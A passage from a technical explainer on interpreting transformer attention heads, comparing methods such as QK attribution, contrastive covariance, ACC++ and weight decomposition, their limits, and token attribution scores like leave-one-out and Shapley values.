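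### Starting from a guess about the concept

QK attribution needs a trained sparse autoencoder for every layer that the researcher wants to study. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid this cost, but the researcher must already suspect which concept matters. Suppose the suspicion is that a head matches categories, so that a request for fruit makes it attend to fruit. The researcher collects many pairs of queries and keys in which the category matches, and many in which it doesn't. Everything else should stay the same as far as possible. The next step is to compare the two averages:

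$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{mismatch}\,].$$

The product $q k^\top$ is a table of every entry of the query multiplied by every entry of the key. The subtraction cancels anything that contributes equally to matched and mismatched pairs, leaving what is due to the concept.

For example, suppose that queries and keys have two entries, each +1 or −1, where the first encodes the category and the second encodes something unrelated. The product of the first entries averages 1 in matched pairs, where they agree, and −1 in mismatched pairs, where they disagree. The other products average 0 in both groups. The difference $\Delta C$ therefore has a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the head compares categories using the first entry alone.

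In a real head, the concept rarely corresponds to single entries, so Lee and colleagues apply singular value decomposition to $\Delta C$, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece pairs one query direction with one key direction and has a size, called its singular value. They keep the fewest pieces that capture 99% of the squared size of $\Delta C$. The number kept is the rank of the concept, and the directions of these pieces span the subspaces that encode it in the queries and keys.

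The researchers first tried the method on a task whose answer they knew. They trained a single head to choose among 16 items, each with two hidden codes and a label. A selector carried the same two codes as one of the items, written in a different form, and the head had to attend to that item and report its label. Each code was a list of numbers whose length the researchers had set. The method recovered both lengths correctly as long as their sum was less than the number of entries in each query or key. In one case, the first code was three numbers, each +1 or −1, and a plot of the recovered subspace showed the eight corners of a cube.

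They also swapped the codes of two items inside the recovered subspaces. Swapping both codes moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less. When the two codes needed more entries than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions, and the method could no longer recover their true lengths. Nobody knows how often this happens in large models.

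Lee and colleagues then studied two behaviours in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. The first was category matching, in heads that attend to the fruits in a list when the prompt asks for fruits. For each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, the concept had rank 1, so a single pair of directions captured it. When they swapped the five-dimensional category part of two tokens' keys, such as a fruit's and an animal's, much of the attention moved to the other token. Swapping random five-dimensional parts had much less effect. Some attention stayed where it was, which suggests that these heads also use information outside the category subspace.

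The second behaviour involved prompts that put nine items into lettered boxes and then asked, for example, which box the jam was in. A model can answer by order (the jam came second, so take the second box) or by identity (take the box that goes with jam). The researchers isolated each with a different comparison. To isolate order, they kept the item in the question fixed, shuffled the items, and compared the box in the matching position with the others. To isolate identity, which they call the lexical mechanism, they kept the boxes the same and changed the item in the question.

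The order subspaces usually had rank 2 or 3, and the lexical ones 9 or 10. Changing either subspace moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. Changing random subspaces of the same rank had almost no effect. The order tests used items absent from the questions used to build the order subspace, so that subspace did not depend on one particular item. Lee and colleagues also ran the interventions for both behaviours on Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

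The subspaces also give a partial account of each attention score. The researchers split the query vector into its order part, its lexical part and the rest, and multiplied each by the key:

$$s_{ij} = s_{ij}^{\text{order}} + s_{ij}^{\text{lexical}} + s_{ij}^{\text{rest}}.$$

In the worked example, the lexical part of the score was larger than the order part, but perhaps only because it had more dimensions. Some of the order part's score went to one wrong box, and some of the lexical part's went to another. These mistakes might not have shown up in the final attention weights. The split also depends on which subspace the researcher removes first, because any overlap counts towards that one. A noticeable share of the score remained unexplained. An unexplained part shows that the guess was incomplete, but it doesn't show what else to look for.

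### What would have stopped the head from attending

A third approach defines a cause counterfactually, as something whose removal would have stopped the attention. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional "signals" that earlier parts of the model write and that a head reads when it attends to a token. Given that a head attended from one token to another, their poster on this work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the problem as finding the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended if those components had written nothing to that subspace.

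This definition can identify a different cause than ranking the terms by size. Suppose the scores are 6.0 for "Sally" and 5.0 for "Tom", and the pair matching any name contributes 3.0 to each. Removing the query-side signal behind that pair lowers both scores by 3.0, so the weight on "Sally" stays at 0.73. Removing the signal behind the aunt-and-uncle pair lowers only the score for "Sally", whose weight falls to 0.27. If a weight below 0.3 counts as not attending, the cause is the aunt-and-uncle signal alone, although the any-name pair was the largest term.

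The original method, attention-causal communication (ACC), did not use the softmax itself. It used a linear stand-in called relative attention, which measures how much a head prefers one token over the average of the others. It also chose the components and the subspace separately. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, changed both in an improved version, ACC++, which works as follows:

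1. Pick a head and the two tokens, and write each token's vector as the sum of what every earlier component (the token embedding, each attention head and each MLP) added to it.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to the head's QK matrix. This gives paired directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with sizes $\sigma_k$, each of which is a possible channel into the head.
3. Treat every combination of one component and one channel as a candidate signal. On the query side, if component $m$ wrote the vector $o_m$, its signal in channel $k$ adds $(o_m \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$ to the score of token $j$, before the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$.
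4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight after softmax. For this, ACC++ uses Integrated Gradients, which adds up how sensitive the weight is to each candidate along a path from a baseline to the candidate's actual value.
5. Remove the top candidates one by one, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold $\tau$. The removed candidates are the cause.

A head in the tenth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers has about 7,500 candidates on the query side, but the procedure needs only one run of the model because it computes every removal from vectors recorded in that run. To trace a whole circuit, it starts from the components that directly affect the output, finds the signals behind their attention, and repeats this for the attention heads that wrote those signals.

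Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ mainly on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". The average ACC++ circuit in Gemma-2 2B had 87 components and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the original ACC. In GPT-2 small, the number of connections fell from 639 to 154. The smaller circuits still met the counterfactual criterion for each traced attention weight, which suggests that many components in the old circuits were unnecessary.

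The criterion concerns one head's attention weight, though, not the model's answer, so the researchers also removed some of the selected signals from the model. This often measurably affected how well it did the task. The step-by-step removal doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set of signals, and a different threshold could give a different set.

ACC++ signals come without names, so language models labelled them. One model read passages in which a signal was strong and proposed a description. A language-model judge then checked whether the description fitted those passages better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test only distinguishes a real pattern from noise, so a signal can pass with a vague description. The share was lowest in the largest model, but three models are too few to establish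 a trend.

The labels did help explain one result. GPT-2 small used different circuits for the naming task depending on whether the person receiving the object came first or second in the opening clause. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer "Kelly" comes second. Four heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" that the labelling model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and an earlier head wrote a matching signal at "to". A later head at "to" then attended to "Kelly" and copied the name.

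In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer "Justin" comes first, so that signal would have pointed to the wrong person. The same later head instead received more general signals about structure and repetition. An analysis that only listed the heads involved would have missed this difference. In Pythia-160M, by contrast, circuits depended more on the surface wording of the prompt than on the order of the names.

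The traces also stop at MLPs. If an MLP wrote the signal that caused a head to attend, ACC++ identifies the MLP but not what caused it to write that signal.

### What each method needs beforehand

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that splits a head's score by the earlier component that wrote each part of the attended-to token's vector. It then traces the contributions back through the model to the input tokens. UNPACK needs one run and no training, gradients or interventions. On GPT-2 small, it assigned the most credit to the correct name in 97 of 100 naming prompts. It identifies which component raised a score, but not what information that component supplied.

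In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) break up the model's weights instead of its vectors. They train a set of simple pieces that add up to the original matrices, so that only a few matter for any one input. The others must be removable in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. Each attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of one query piece and one key piece, and a piece can span several heads.

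In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, many heads in one layer attended to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this largely to one query piece and one key piece that those heads shared. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query pieces made no visible difference. Studying the heads separately would have meant explaining the same behaviour several times.

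| Method | Needed beforehand | What the researcher gets | Models studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | Trained features for the layers of interest | The score as a list of labelled feature pairs | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Contrastive covariance | A guessed concept, with matched and mismatched examples | The concept's subspaces and its share of the score | Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 3-4B |
| ACC++ | A threshold for the attention weight | A small set of signals whose removal stops the attention | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, mGPT, Gemma-2 2B |
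| UNPACK | Nothing trained or guessed | Contributions from earlier components and input tokens | GPT-2 small, Pythia up to 6.9 billion parameters |
| Weight decomposition | Trained pieces of the model's own weights | The score as pairs of pieces that can span heads | A model with 67 million parameters |

QK attribution is the best starting point when a good set of features already exists, because it can find pairs that nobody thought to look for, as in the banana case. Collections such as Gemma Scope 2 provide trained features for some open models, which saves much of the work. However, the quality of the labels depends on the quality of the features, and many features do not reappear when researchers repeat the training.

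Contrastive covariance suits a researcher who has a specific hypothesis and can write hundreds or thousands of controlled prompts. It can support or weaken that hypothesis but can't suggest another. ACC++ needs neither features nor a hypothesis, so it is the easiest to apply to a new open model, and the researcher interprets the results afterwards. All five methods need the model's internal vectors or weights, so none of them can be used on a commercial model that only takes prompts and returns replies.

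## Why no trace is complete

The terms of a QK attribution add up exactly to the attention score however good or bad the features are, because the error term is defined as whatever the features leave out. Even a dictionary with no features would give the right total, with the whole score in the bias and error terms.

Bushnaq and colleagues, who split a model's weights into pieces that sum to the original matrices, describe an extreme case of the same problem. Someone could invent a separate piece for every text in the training data, each chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text by itself, and then add one last piece to make the total equal the model's weights. These pieces would reproduce every output on those texts, but they would only be a lookup table. Building it wouldn't require looking inside the model, and it wouldn't help with a new text.

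A complete account would have to predict how much an attention head attends to each token on any input and trace the causes of that attention back to the input tokens. An account whose attribution scores sum exactly to the value they explain may do neither.

### What the error terms hide

Small errors in the vectors can become larger errors in the score, because the score multiplies two vectors together. Suppose a head's score depends on a single direction, and the vectors of the attending and attended-to tokens each have a size of 10 along it. If features account for 9 of the 10 on each side, pairs of features explain only 81 of the product of 100, so a 10% shortfall in each vector leaves 19% of the score unexplained.

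The shortfall could also be worse for a particular head than for the whole vector. A head reads perhaps 128 directions from a vector with thousands of entries, and a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the whole vector, without extra weight on the directions that head reads.

An error term also stops the trace. Researchers can look for the causes of a labelled feature in earlier layers, but they can't do this for an error term, which is an unlabelled leftover vector. In the multiple-choice example, Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature. The graph suggested that this feature came from two groups of earlier features, one for 1945 as the end of World War II and one for the phrase "end of World War 2" in the question. Error terms hid the inputs from other tokens that Kamath and colleagues needed to see how the model combined the two. The trace shows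 how Haiku used the information that 1945 was correct, but not how it worked that out.

It is unclear how far better autoencoders can fix this. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that newer designs have improved the features but brought no progress in understanding the error term, which "might even be irreducible". If that guess is right, part of most attention scores will never have a label.

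### Features have causes too

Even with no errors, a breakdown only goes back as far as the features that the head reads. Haiku completed the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", and the heads involved responded partly to an "opposite" feature on the query side. When Kamath and colleagues turned that feature down, Haiku predicted "petit" again, or French synonyms for it. The feature therefore affects the prediction. It presumably comes from the word "contraire", but showing that would require a separate trace.

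In the passage about a trip to Zambia, for example, one head attended to an unrelated "a" because an earlier head had copied a Zambia feature there from the name of a charity. The explanation of why the earlier head attended to the charity's name depends in turn on features from still earlier layers.

The number of possible routes also grows quickly with each layer. In a model with 64 heads per layer, such as Llama-3.1-70B, information that crosses one attention layer can go through any of the 64 heads or stay in the residual stream, which makes 65 options. Two layers allow 4,225 routes (65²), three allow about 275,000, and five allow more than a billion, not counting the different tokens at which the information could stop along the way.

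Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using features at every layer, but the results may then hold only for one prompt. They had also tried to break up the routes by training features on the output of each attention layer, and by replacing attention layers with a kind of transcoder. With both methods, errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the results. They suggest that a search algorithm might find the important routes without these compromises, but they haven't built one.

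Whatever method they use, researchers have to discard most of the graph to make it readable. Bushnaq and colleagues found that even simple prompts usually activate hundreds of their pieces. To find which ones their small model needed to predict "her" after "The princess lost", they pruned the graph in two ways. In the lenient version, they kept the chosen pieces, switched off everything else and checked that the model still predicted "her". In the strict version, the prediction also had to hold with the other pieces active in any mixture, including mixtures chosen to disrupt it.

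In case studies by Bushnaq and colleagues, the lenient graphs were much smaller and often looked easy to interpret. The researchers consider these graphs misleading because many of the pieces they leave out as irrelevant can change the answer when altered. So a trace may be short and readable because it leaves out too much.

The paper also points out that no graph of this kind, including its own, is a full explanation. The graph records how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone.

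### Other heads compensate

Researchers usually check a trace by removing a component and measuring the effect, but this works badly if the rest of the model compensates. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "Sally". When a researcher removes it, a later head raises its own contribution from 0.5 to 2.5, so the logit falls by only 1. The experiment makes the first head's direct contribution look a third of its actual size.

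*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer in models recalling facts, another layer's effect increased. They found this surprising because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so it seems to gain nothing from being able to compensate for the loss.

A model can also compensate for the loss of a single head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined the heads of the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. For each head, the researchers took the 2% of tokens where its direct effect on the model's output was largest, and compared that effect with how much the model's output changed when they replaced the head's output. For many heads in later layers, the change was smaller than the direct effect implied. Because the compensation was only partial, removing a head still gives some information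 about it.

This is probably why Kamath and colleagues had to steer 3% to 10% of all heads in the Sally example, but fewer than half as many once they froze the attention of the other heads.

Freezing the other heads gives a cleaner measure of what one head does, but it measures a model that can't respond as it normally would. Measurements with and without freezing are therefore useful for different questions. *The Hydra Effect* raises the question of whether the responsible component is the layer that produced the effect in the intact model or the parts that take over once that layer is gone. More experiments won't settle this. To explain how the model produced "Sally" on this run, we should probably look at the original layer, but to stop the model from saying "Sally" we also have to deal with the parts that take over.

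### Competition between tokens

QK attribution explains a token's score, but not how that score compares with the scores of other tokens. With "Sally" at 6 and "Tom" at 5, the weight on "Sally" was 0.73. If a different sentence about Tom raises the score of "Tom" to 7, the weight on "Sally" falls to 0.27. The breakdown of the score of "Sally" can't explain this fall, because the score is still 6 and every term in the breakdown is the same as before.

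Many low-scoring tokens can together receive more attention than one high-scoring token. If one token scores 6 and 1,000 others score 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.29, because $e^6$ is about 403. The other thousand together get 71% of the attention, though none of them would look worth explaining on its own.

For two tokens there is a simple remedy. The ratio of their weights depends only on the difference between their scores,

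$$\ln\frac{a_{\text{Sally}}}{a_{\text{Tom}}} = s_{\text{Sally}} - s_{\text{Tom}},$$

so a researcher can subtract one breakdown from the other. Whatever adds equally to both scores then cancels out, and what remains is the reason for preferring one name to the other. In a long text, however, there are thousands of such comparisons. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every token, including the negative ones that push attention away, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter and must look for them by hand.

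Competition may also be how some heads make decisions. A head can follow the rule "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. This is how the head in Gemma 7B behaves when it attends to a preceding apostrophe if there is one, and otherwise to the opening marker. Luger and colleagues would like to know how common such rules are. Their work examined one pair of tokens at a time, so it would have missed these rules.

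Softmax also causes problems for gradients. When a token already has nearly all the weight, a small change in its score barely changes that weight. At a weight of 0.99, the gradient is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01 per unit of score. Based on that gradient, lowering the score by 6 should reduce the weight by about 0.06, to 0.93, but the weight actually falls to 0.20. Bushnaq and colleagues mention this as a known weakness of gradient-based graphs, including their own. Such graphs tend to understate what caused the attention where it is most decisive.

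### Three heads on ordinary text

All these problems arise even on a single prompt. Predicting what a head will do on new text is harder still, as Luger and colleagues found when they used HeadVis to study attention heads in Haiku.

Some heads were easy to understand. In one poem, a head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main pair of features matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that followed an "ee" sound, and the head copied the line break. This is the same mechanism as in the Sally example, with sounds instead of names.

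Research on how Haiku decides where to break a line had already identified another head. Together with other heads, it computes the width of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from the second half of a long word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and between the two tokens of a year, as from "776" to "1" in "1776".

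To check that the three jobs also differed inside the head, Luger and colleagues plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most. The jobs formed separate clusters each time. The researchers treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, not proof, but these plots matched the patterns in the text, and few examples fell outside the three jobs.

The explanation of the head's year job turned out to be incomplete. Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence and found that the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this limit. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and the attributions paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggested that the head did this for all thousand years. Luger and colleagues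 don't explain why the limit exists.

Researchers could find the limit only because there are few enough years to test them all. Most behaviours have too many possible inputs for that, so an equally convincing explanation of another attention head could fail on inputs that nobody has tested.

The second head selects the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained one. It also helped Haiku classify the sentiment of a text and write a dialogue between two speakers. In each case the head copied whatever content was stored at the token it attended to, but different features made it attend. A plot of its queries, keys and outputs showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

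To test whether this head has one job or many similar ones, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps to nearly the same direction. The closest ones also marked content as relevant in some way, but in settings other than multiple choice. These features are almost unrelated in the residual stream, but the head maps them close together, as if they were the same thing. By contrast, when they did this for a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

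Their best guess is that the head has a single, general job of finding the content the model is about to repeat. They aren't fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and couldn't describe the job precisely enough to test. A person or another model could check a precise description against thousands of texts and mark the ones that don't fit. "Attends to relevant content" is too vague for that, since almost any useful attention would fit.

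The third head tends to attend between things that don't belong together. It gave more attention to the foreign city in 98% of 185 test sentences. One clue came from a passage about basketball, where the head attended to the player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In test sentences, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia in a list of European countries, and from "Madrid" more to Messi, who never played for a Madrid club, than to Modrić, who did.

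To see how the head's matrices do this, Luger and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had an average similarity of 0.17. After the head turned the countries into queries and the cities into keys, the average was −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries. A country's query therefore lowers the scores of its own cities and has little effect on those of foreign cities.

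This mechanism makes a clear prediction, which held on sentences written to test it but much less well on ordinary text. The head was active in some passages that weren't about places, and in others where all the places came from the same region, so there was no odd one out.

Even the Zambia passage fits only partly. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, cut the attention on "a" to 0.10, almost as far as "Zambia" had. But the median weight for the other African countries was 0.27, and it would have stayed near 0.87 if the rule depended only on whether the country was foreign. The attention also comes from the out-of-place country here, whereas in the test sentences it went to the out-of-place city. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found part of what the head does with places, and it may do other things too.

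### Looking for a better unit than the head

Researchers made progress with MLPs once they stopped trying to interpret single neurons and trained transcoders to find better units. Luger and colleagues would like to do the same for attention. They call the missing units attentional features. Each would do one job, with its own rule for where to look and what to copy, so it would be more like a small attention head than like the features in a QK attribution. They list four obstacles:

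1. Nobody knows what attentional features generally look like.
2. One head can do several unrelated jobs (head polysemanticity).
3. One job may be spread over several heads (attention superposition).
4. A single job may be high-rank, meaning that it depends on many pairs of query and key directions at once.

For now, researchers deal with the first obstacle by studying ordinary heads as a substitute. According to Luger and colleagues, long texts are especially poorly understood because they involve heads that often attend over long distances, which researchers have studied less.

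The second obstacle, that one head can have several functions, also weakens experiments. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that removing such a head disrupts all of its functions at once, so the result can show that the head matters without showing what it does. It adds that the problem appears to get worse in larger models, where each head has more functions.

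A head can separate its jobs more easily than a neuron can. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write along many independent directions, so it can use a different one for each job. The line-width head might separate its three jobs this way, but Luger and colleagues haven't established whether it does.

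The evidence for the third obstacle is stronger in aggregate than in any single case. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, April 2025) describes training 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer in an 18-layer model, with each feature able to use a mixture of heads. When every feature was restricted to one head, the same accuracy usually required two to four times as many active features, and more of the features attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

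They also trained one dictionary on two layers together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries with the same error. This suggests that some jobs extend across layers as well. They asked readers to treat all this like preliminary results at a lab meeting. A year later, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example of a job spread over several heads in a real large language model.

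Bushnaq and colleagues have the closest thing to a complete trace, in their model with 67 million parameters. In the layer they studied, no query or key piece was confined to one head, and the pair of pieces behind attention to recent tokens acted across most of the layer's heads. The heads seemed to copy somewhat different information from those tokens, which could explain why several are involved.

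Another pair in the same layer made verbs like "is" attend back to "it", mostly through one head with a small contribution from a second. It sometimes linked a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. These examples are evidence that single heads can be the wrong unit. But Luger and colleagues are looking for a job that makes no sense in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together, and these examples don't quite fit that description. One head in the small model puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so anyone could have noticed that behaviour by looking at that head alone.

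Unlike the others, the fourth obstacle would remain even if someone found the right units. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild a head's attention pattern from simple features, each with one query direction and one key direction, but couldn't match the pattern well with a reasonable number of them. In nearly every version, about 1,000 features that did the same kind of matching as in the Sally example accounted for almost all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't help. They suspected that the features were too simple, and moved on to ones with several directions on each side.

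It is still unclear how many directions a typical job needs. Luger and colleagues hope that most need between two and six, since researchers have already interpreted objects of about that size, but some may need nearly as many as the head has. Most of the concepts that Lee and colleagues studied in Llama 3.1-8B would be manageable, but matching the identity of an item needed nine or ten pairs of directions, and that was only part of what those heads responded to.

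Luger and colleagues are still optimistic. They found the line-width head without much searching and expect to find more like it. Researchers can also use this head to test whether a new method can split it into three heads, one for each job, that together reproduce the original output. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, so they may be inclined to think well of it, but others can now look for themselves. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin opened a version on the website Neuronpedia with more than 36,000 heads from 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, 2026).

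### Which gaps might be permanent

Anyone with a model's weights can compute every head's attention on any input and trace the arithmetic back to the tokens. This is, in a sense, a complete account, but no person can understand billions of multiplications. A useful account has to be much shorter, and the question is how much it can be shortened before it becomes wrong.

Three of the gaps look practical. The scores of competing tokens are all available, but researchers lack a good way to sort them. Better search could help them handle the many routes through the heads. They can also measure compensation and freeze other heads to separate its effect from the rest, provided they say which question they are answering.

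All of this evidence comes from models well behind today's strongest. Luger, Kamath and their colleagues studied Haiku 3.5, a model from 2024, and most of the other studies used models with between 67 million and 8 billion parameters. If each head has more functions in a larger model, the gaps in its traces will be wider. But larger models also have more heads to divide those functions among, and none of these studies tested which effect is stronger.

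Error terms may be permanent, at least for methods based on sparse autoencoders. Splitting the weights into pieces avoids leftover vectors, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces changed the model's output drastically. They searched for the most damaging combinations and measured the change in output probabilities using KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320 steps.

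They expect to do better with improved training, but they don't think perfect robustness is the right goal. A test that is too lenient accepts explanations that are only lookup tables, while one that is too strict can reject a good explanation because of random noise in parts of the model that are hardly involved. They have no fully satisfying way to decide how strict the test should be, but suggest basing it on the changes that people realistically want to make to the model.

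High-rank jobs are the other candidate. If a head uses close to 128 pairs of directions for one job, and those pairs can't be separated into simpler jobs, a correct description of the job would have to cover all of them. Such a description might predict the head's attention perfectly and still be too complicated for anyone to follow.

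## Choosing an attribution score

A researcher who can't fully trace the causes of attention can still measure how much each token affects the output. This takes less knowledge of the model's internals, and some scores need none. But a token's effect can reasonably be defined in several ways, which give different results even in very simple cases.

Suppose a prompt states twice that the user's aunt is named Sally, then asks for her name. The model answers "Sally" with probability 0.9 if the prompt contains one or both statements, and 0.1 if it contains neither. Each mention gets a score of 0, 0.4 or 0.8 depending on the attribution method, and all three scores are calculated correctly.

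### Removing tokens

Leave-one-out ablation, which Jain and Wallace used on single words, also works on longer pieces of text. The score of piece $i$ is

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i),$$

where $f$ is the chosen output, here the probability of "Sally". Each mention scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because the other one is still there. A prompt with $n$ tokens takes $n + 1$ runs of the model. The researcher needs only the probability of a given reply, which is easy to get from a model on one's own computer but often not from a commercial service.

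For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, running the model once per token may take too much compute. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the leave-one-out values together. They let tokens fade out gradually and measure how the output's gradient changes in random directions, each of which affects many tokens at once. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the number of evaluations grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and does not depend on the length of the prompt. They prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

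The guarantee requires the model to be "stable", which roughly means that the effects of tokens in combination shrink quickly as the combinations get larger. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. Their method needs gradients, so it can't be used without access to the model's internals, and each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run. It also estimates the same quantity as before, so both mentions of Sally would still score about 0.

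Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. To compute them for a prompt, start with none of the tokens, add them one at a time in a random order, and record how much each one changes the output when it arrives. A token's Shapley value is its average change over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(\text{tokens before } i \text{ in } \pi, \text{ plus } i) - v(\text{tokens before } i \text{ in } \pi)\right],$$

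where $v$ is the output when only those tokens are present. The two mentions of Sally have only two possible orders. Whichever comes first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other adds nothing. Each mention therefore averages (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, and the two values sum to the full difference of 0.8.

There is a good argument for this average. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies four conditions: the scores sum to the total, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never changes anything gets 0, and when games are added together, each player's scores add too. Computing the exact values takes a run for every subset, or about a million runs for 20 pieces of text, so researchers usually sample random orders instead. With 100 orders and 50 sentences, this takes about 5,000 runs, and halving the random error takes four times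 as many.

Leave-one-out instead overstates the combined effect of two tokens that work only together. If the probability were 0.9 with both tokens and 0.1 otherwise, removing either one would lower it by 0.8, and the two scores would sum to 1.6, twice the actual difference. Shapley values would again be 0.4 each. So a researcher can't tell from a Shapley value of 0.4 whether the tokens duplicate each other or depend on each other, and would need to know this before deleting one.

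### Which decision each score suits

Leave-one-out is useful for shortening the prompt by deleting only one mention. The score of 0 correctly predicts that this will do no harm. But deleting every token with a score of 0 would be a mistake, because removing both mentions lowers the probability to 0.1. Anyone pruning a prompt this way has to recompute the scores after each deletion.

Shapley values suit someone who wants to divide credit. Suppose the two statements come from different documents and the reader wants to know which documents support the answer. Leave-one-out scores of zero for both would suggest that neither does. *TracLLM* (2025) describes this problem for a model that reads long documents. When two texts support the same answer, such as a date, leave-one-out can miss both. This matters if someone has planted false information in several places, since the remaining copies can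 still support the answer when one is removed.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same problem when scoring AI agents instead of tokens. When each agent had a clone that did the same work, leave-one-out failed, while a fair division would have given the clones equal credit. For pruning documents, *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out reasonable when computing power is limited, but not the best choice when accuracy and robustness matter more.

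Shapley values can mislead a reader who looks only at the ranking, even though they divide credit fairly. If the prompt stated the name eight times, and any one mention were enough to produce the full effect of 0.8, each mention would have a Shapley value of 0.1. A word that appears once and adds 0.15 would then rank above every mention of the name, though the name matters far more. Researchers can measure the name's full effect by removing all the mentions together.

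### Fitting a regression to random deletions

An approach that takes less compute is to delete random sets of tokens or sentences, record the output each time, and fit a linear model that predicts the output from which pieces were present. Its coefficients are the scores. LIME, a general method for explaining predictions, works this way, and ContextCite applies the idea to documents in a prompt. If most pieces have little effect, this can take fewer runs than there are pieces.

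If the sample contains prompts with both mentions, only the first, only the second and neither in equal numbers, each coefficient is 0.4. The fitted line predicts a probability of 0.3 with neither mention, 0.7 with one and 1.1 with both. A probability of 1.1 is impossible, and the line doesn't capture the main fact about the prompt, that the second mention adds nothing. Researchers often convert probabilities to log-odds before fitting, which prevents impossible values, but a sum of separate effects still can't represent two mentions that can substitute for each other.

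### Using gradients

Gradients avoid separate runs for each token. If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the vector that the model looks up for it, then gradient times input is

$$\phi_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}.$$

A researcher can compute the scores of all tokens with one forward and one backward pass through the model, but needs access to the model's internals.

To apply this to the repeated name, we need to define the probability when a mention is only partly present. Let $a$ and $b$ measure how present the first and second mentions are, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and suppose the probability is $f = 0.1 + 0.8(a + b - ab)$, which matches all four known cases. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $0.8(1 - b)$, which is 0 when $b = 1$. The same holds for $b$ when $a = 1$, so gradient times input gives each mention a score of 0, as leave-one-out does.

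Gradient times input can also give a score of almost 0 to a token that nothing else duplicates. Sarpong and Commey use the function $1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises from 0 to 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. At $x = 1$ the slope is only 0.034, so gradient times input assigns 0.034 to an input responsible for the whole rise. Leave-one-out would assign it 0.993.

Integrated Gradients addresses this by adding up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

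$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 g_i\big((1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha x\big)\,d\alpha,$$

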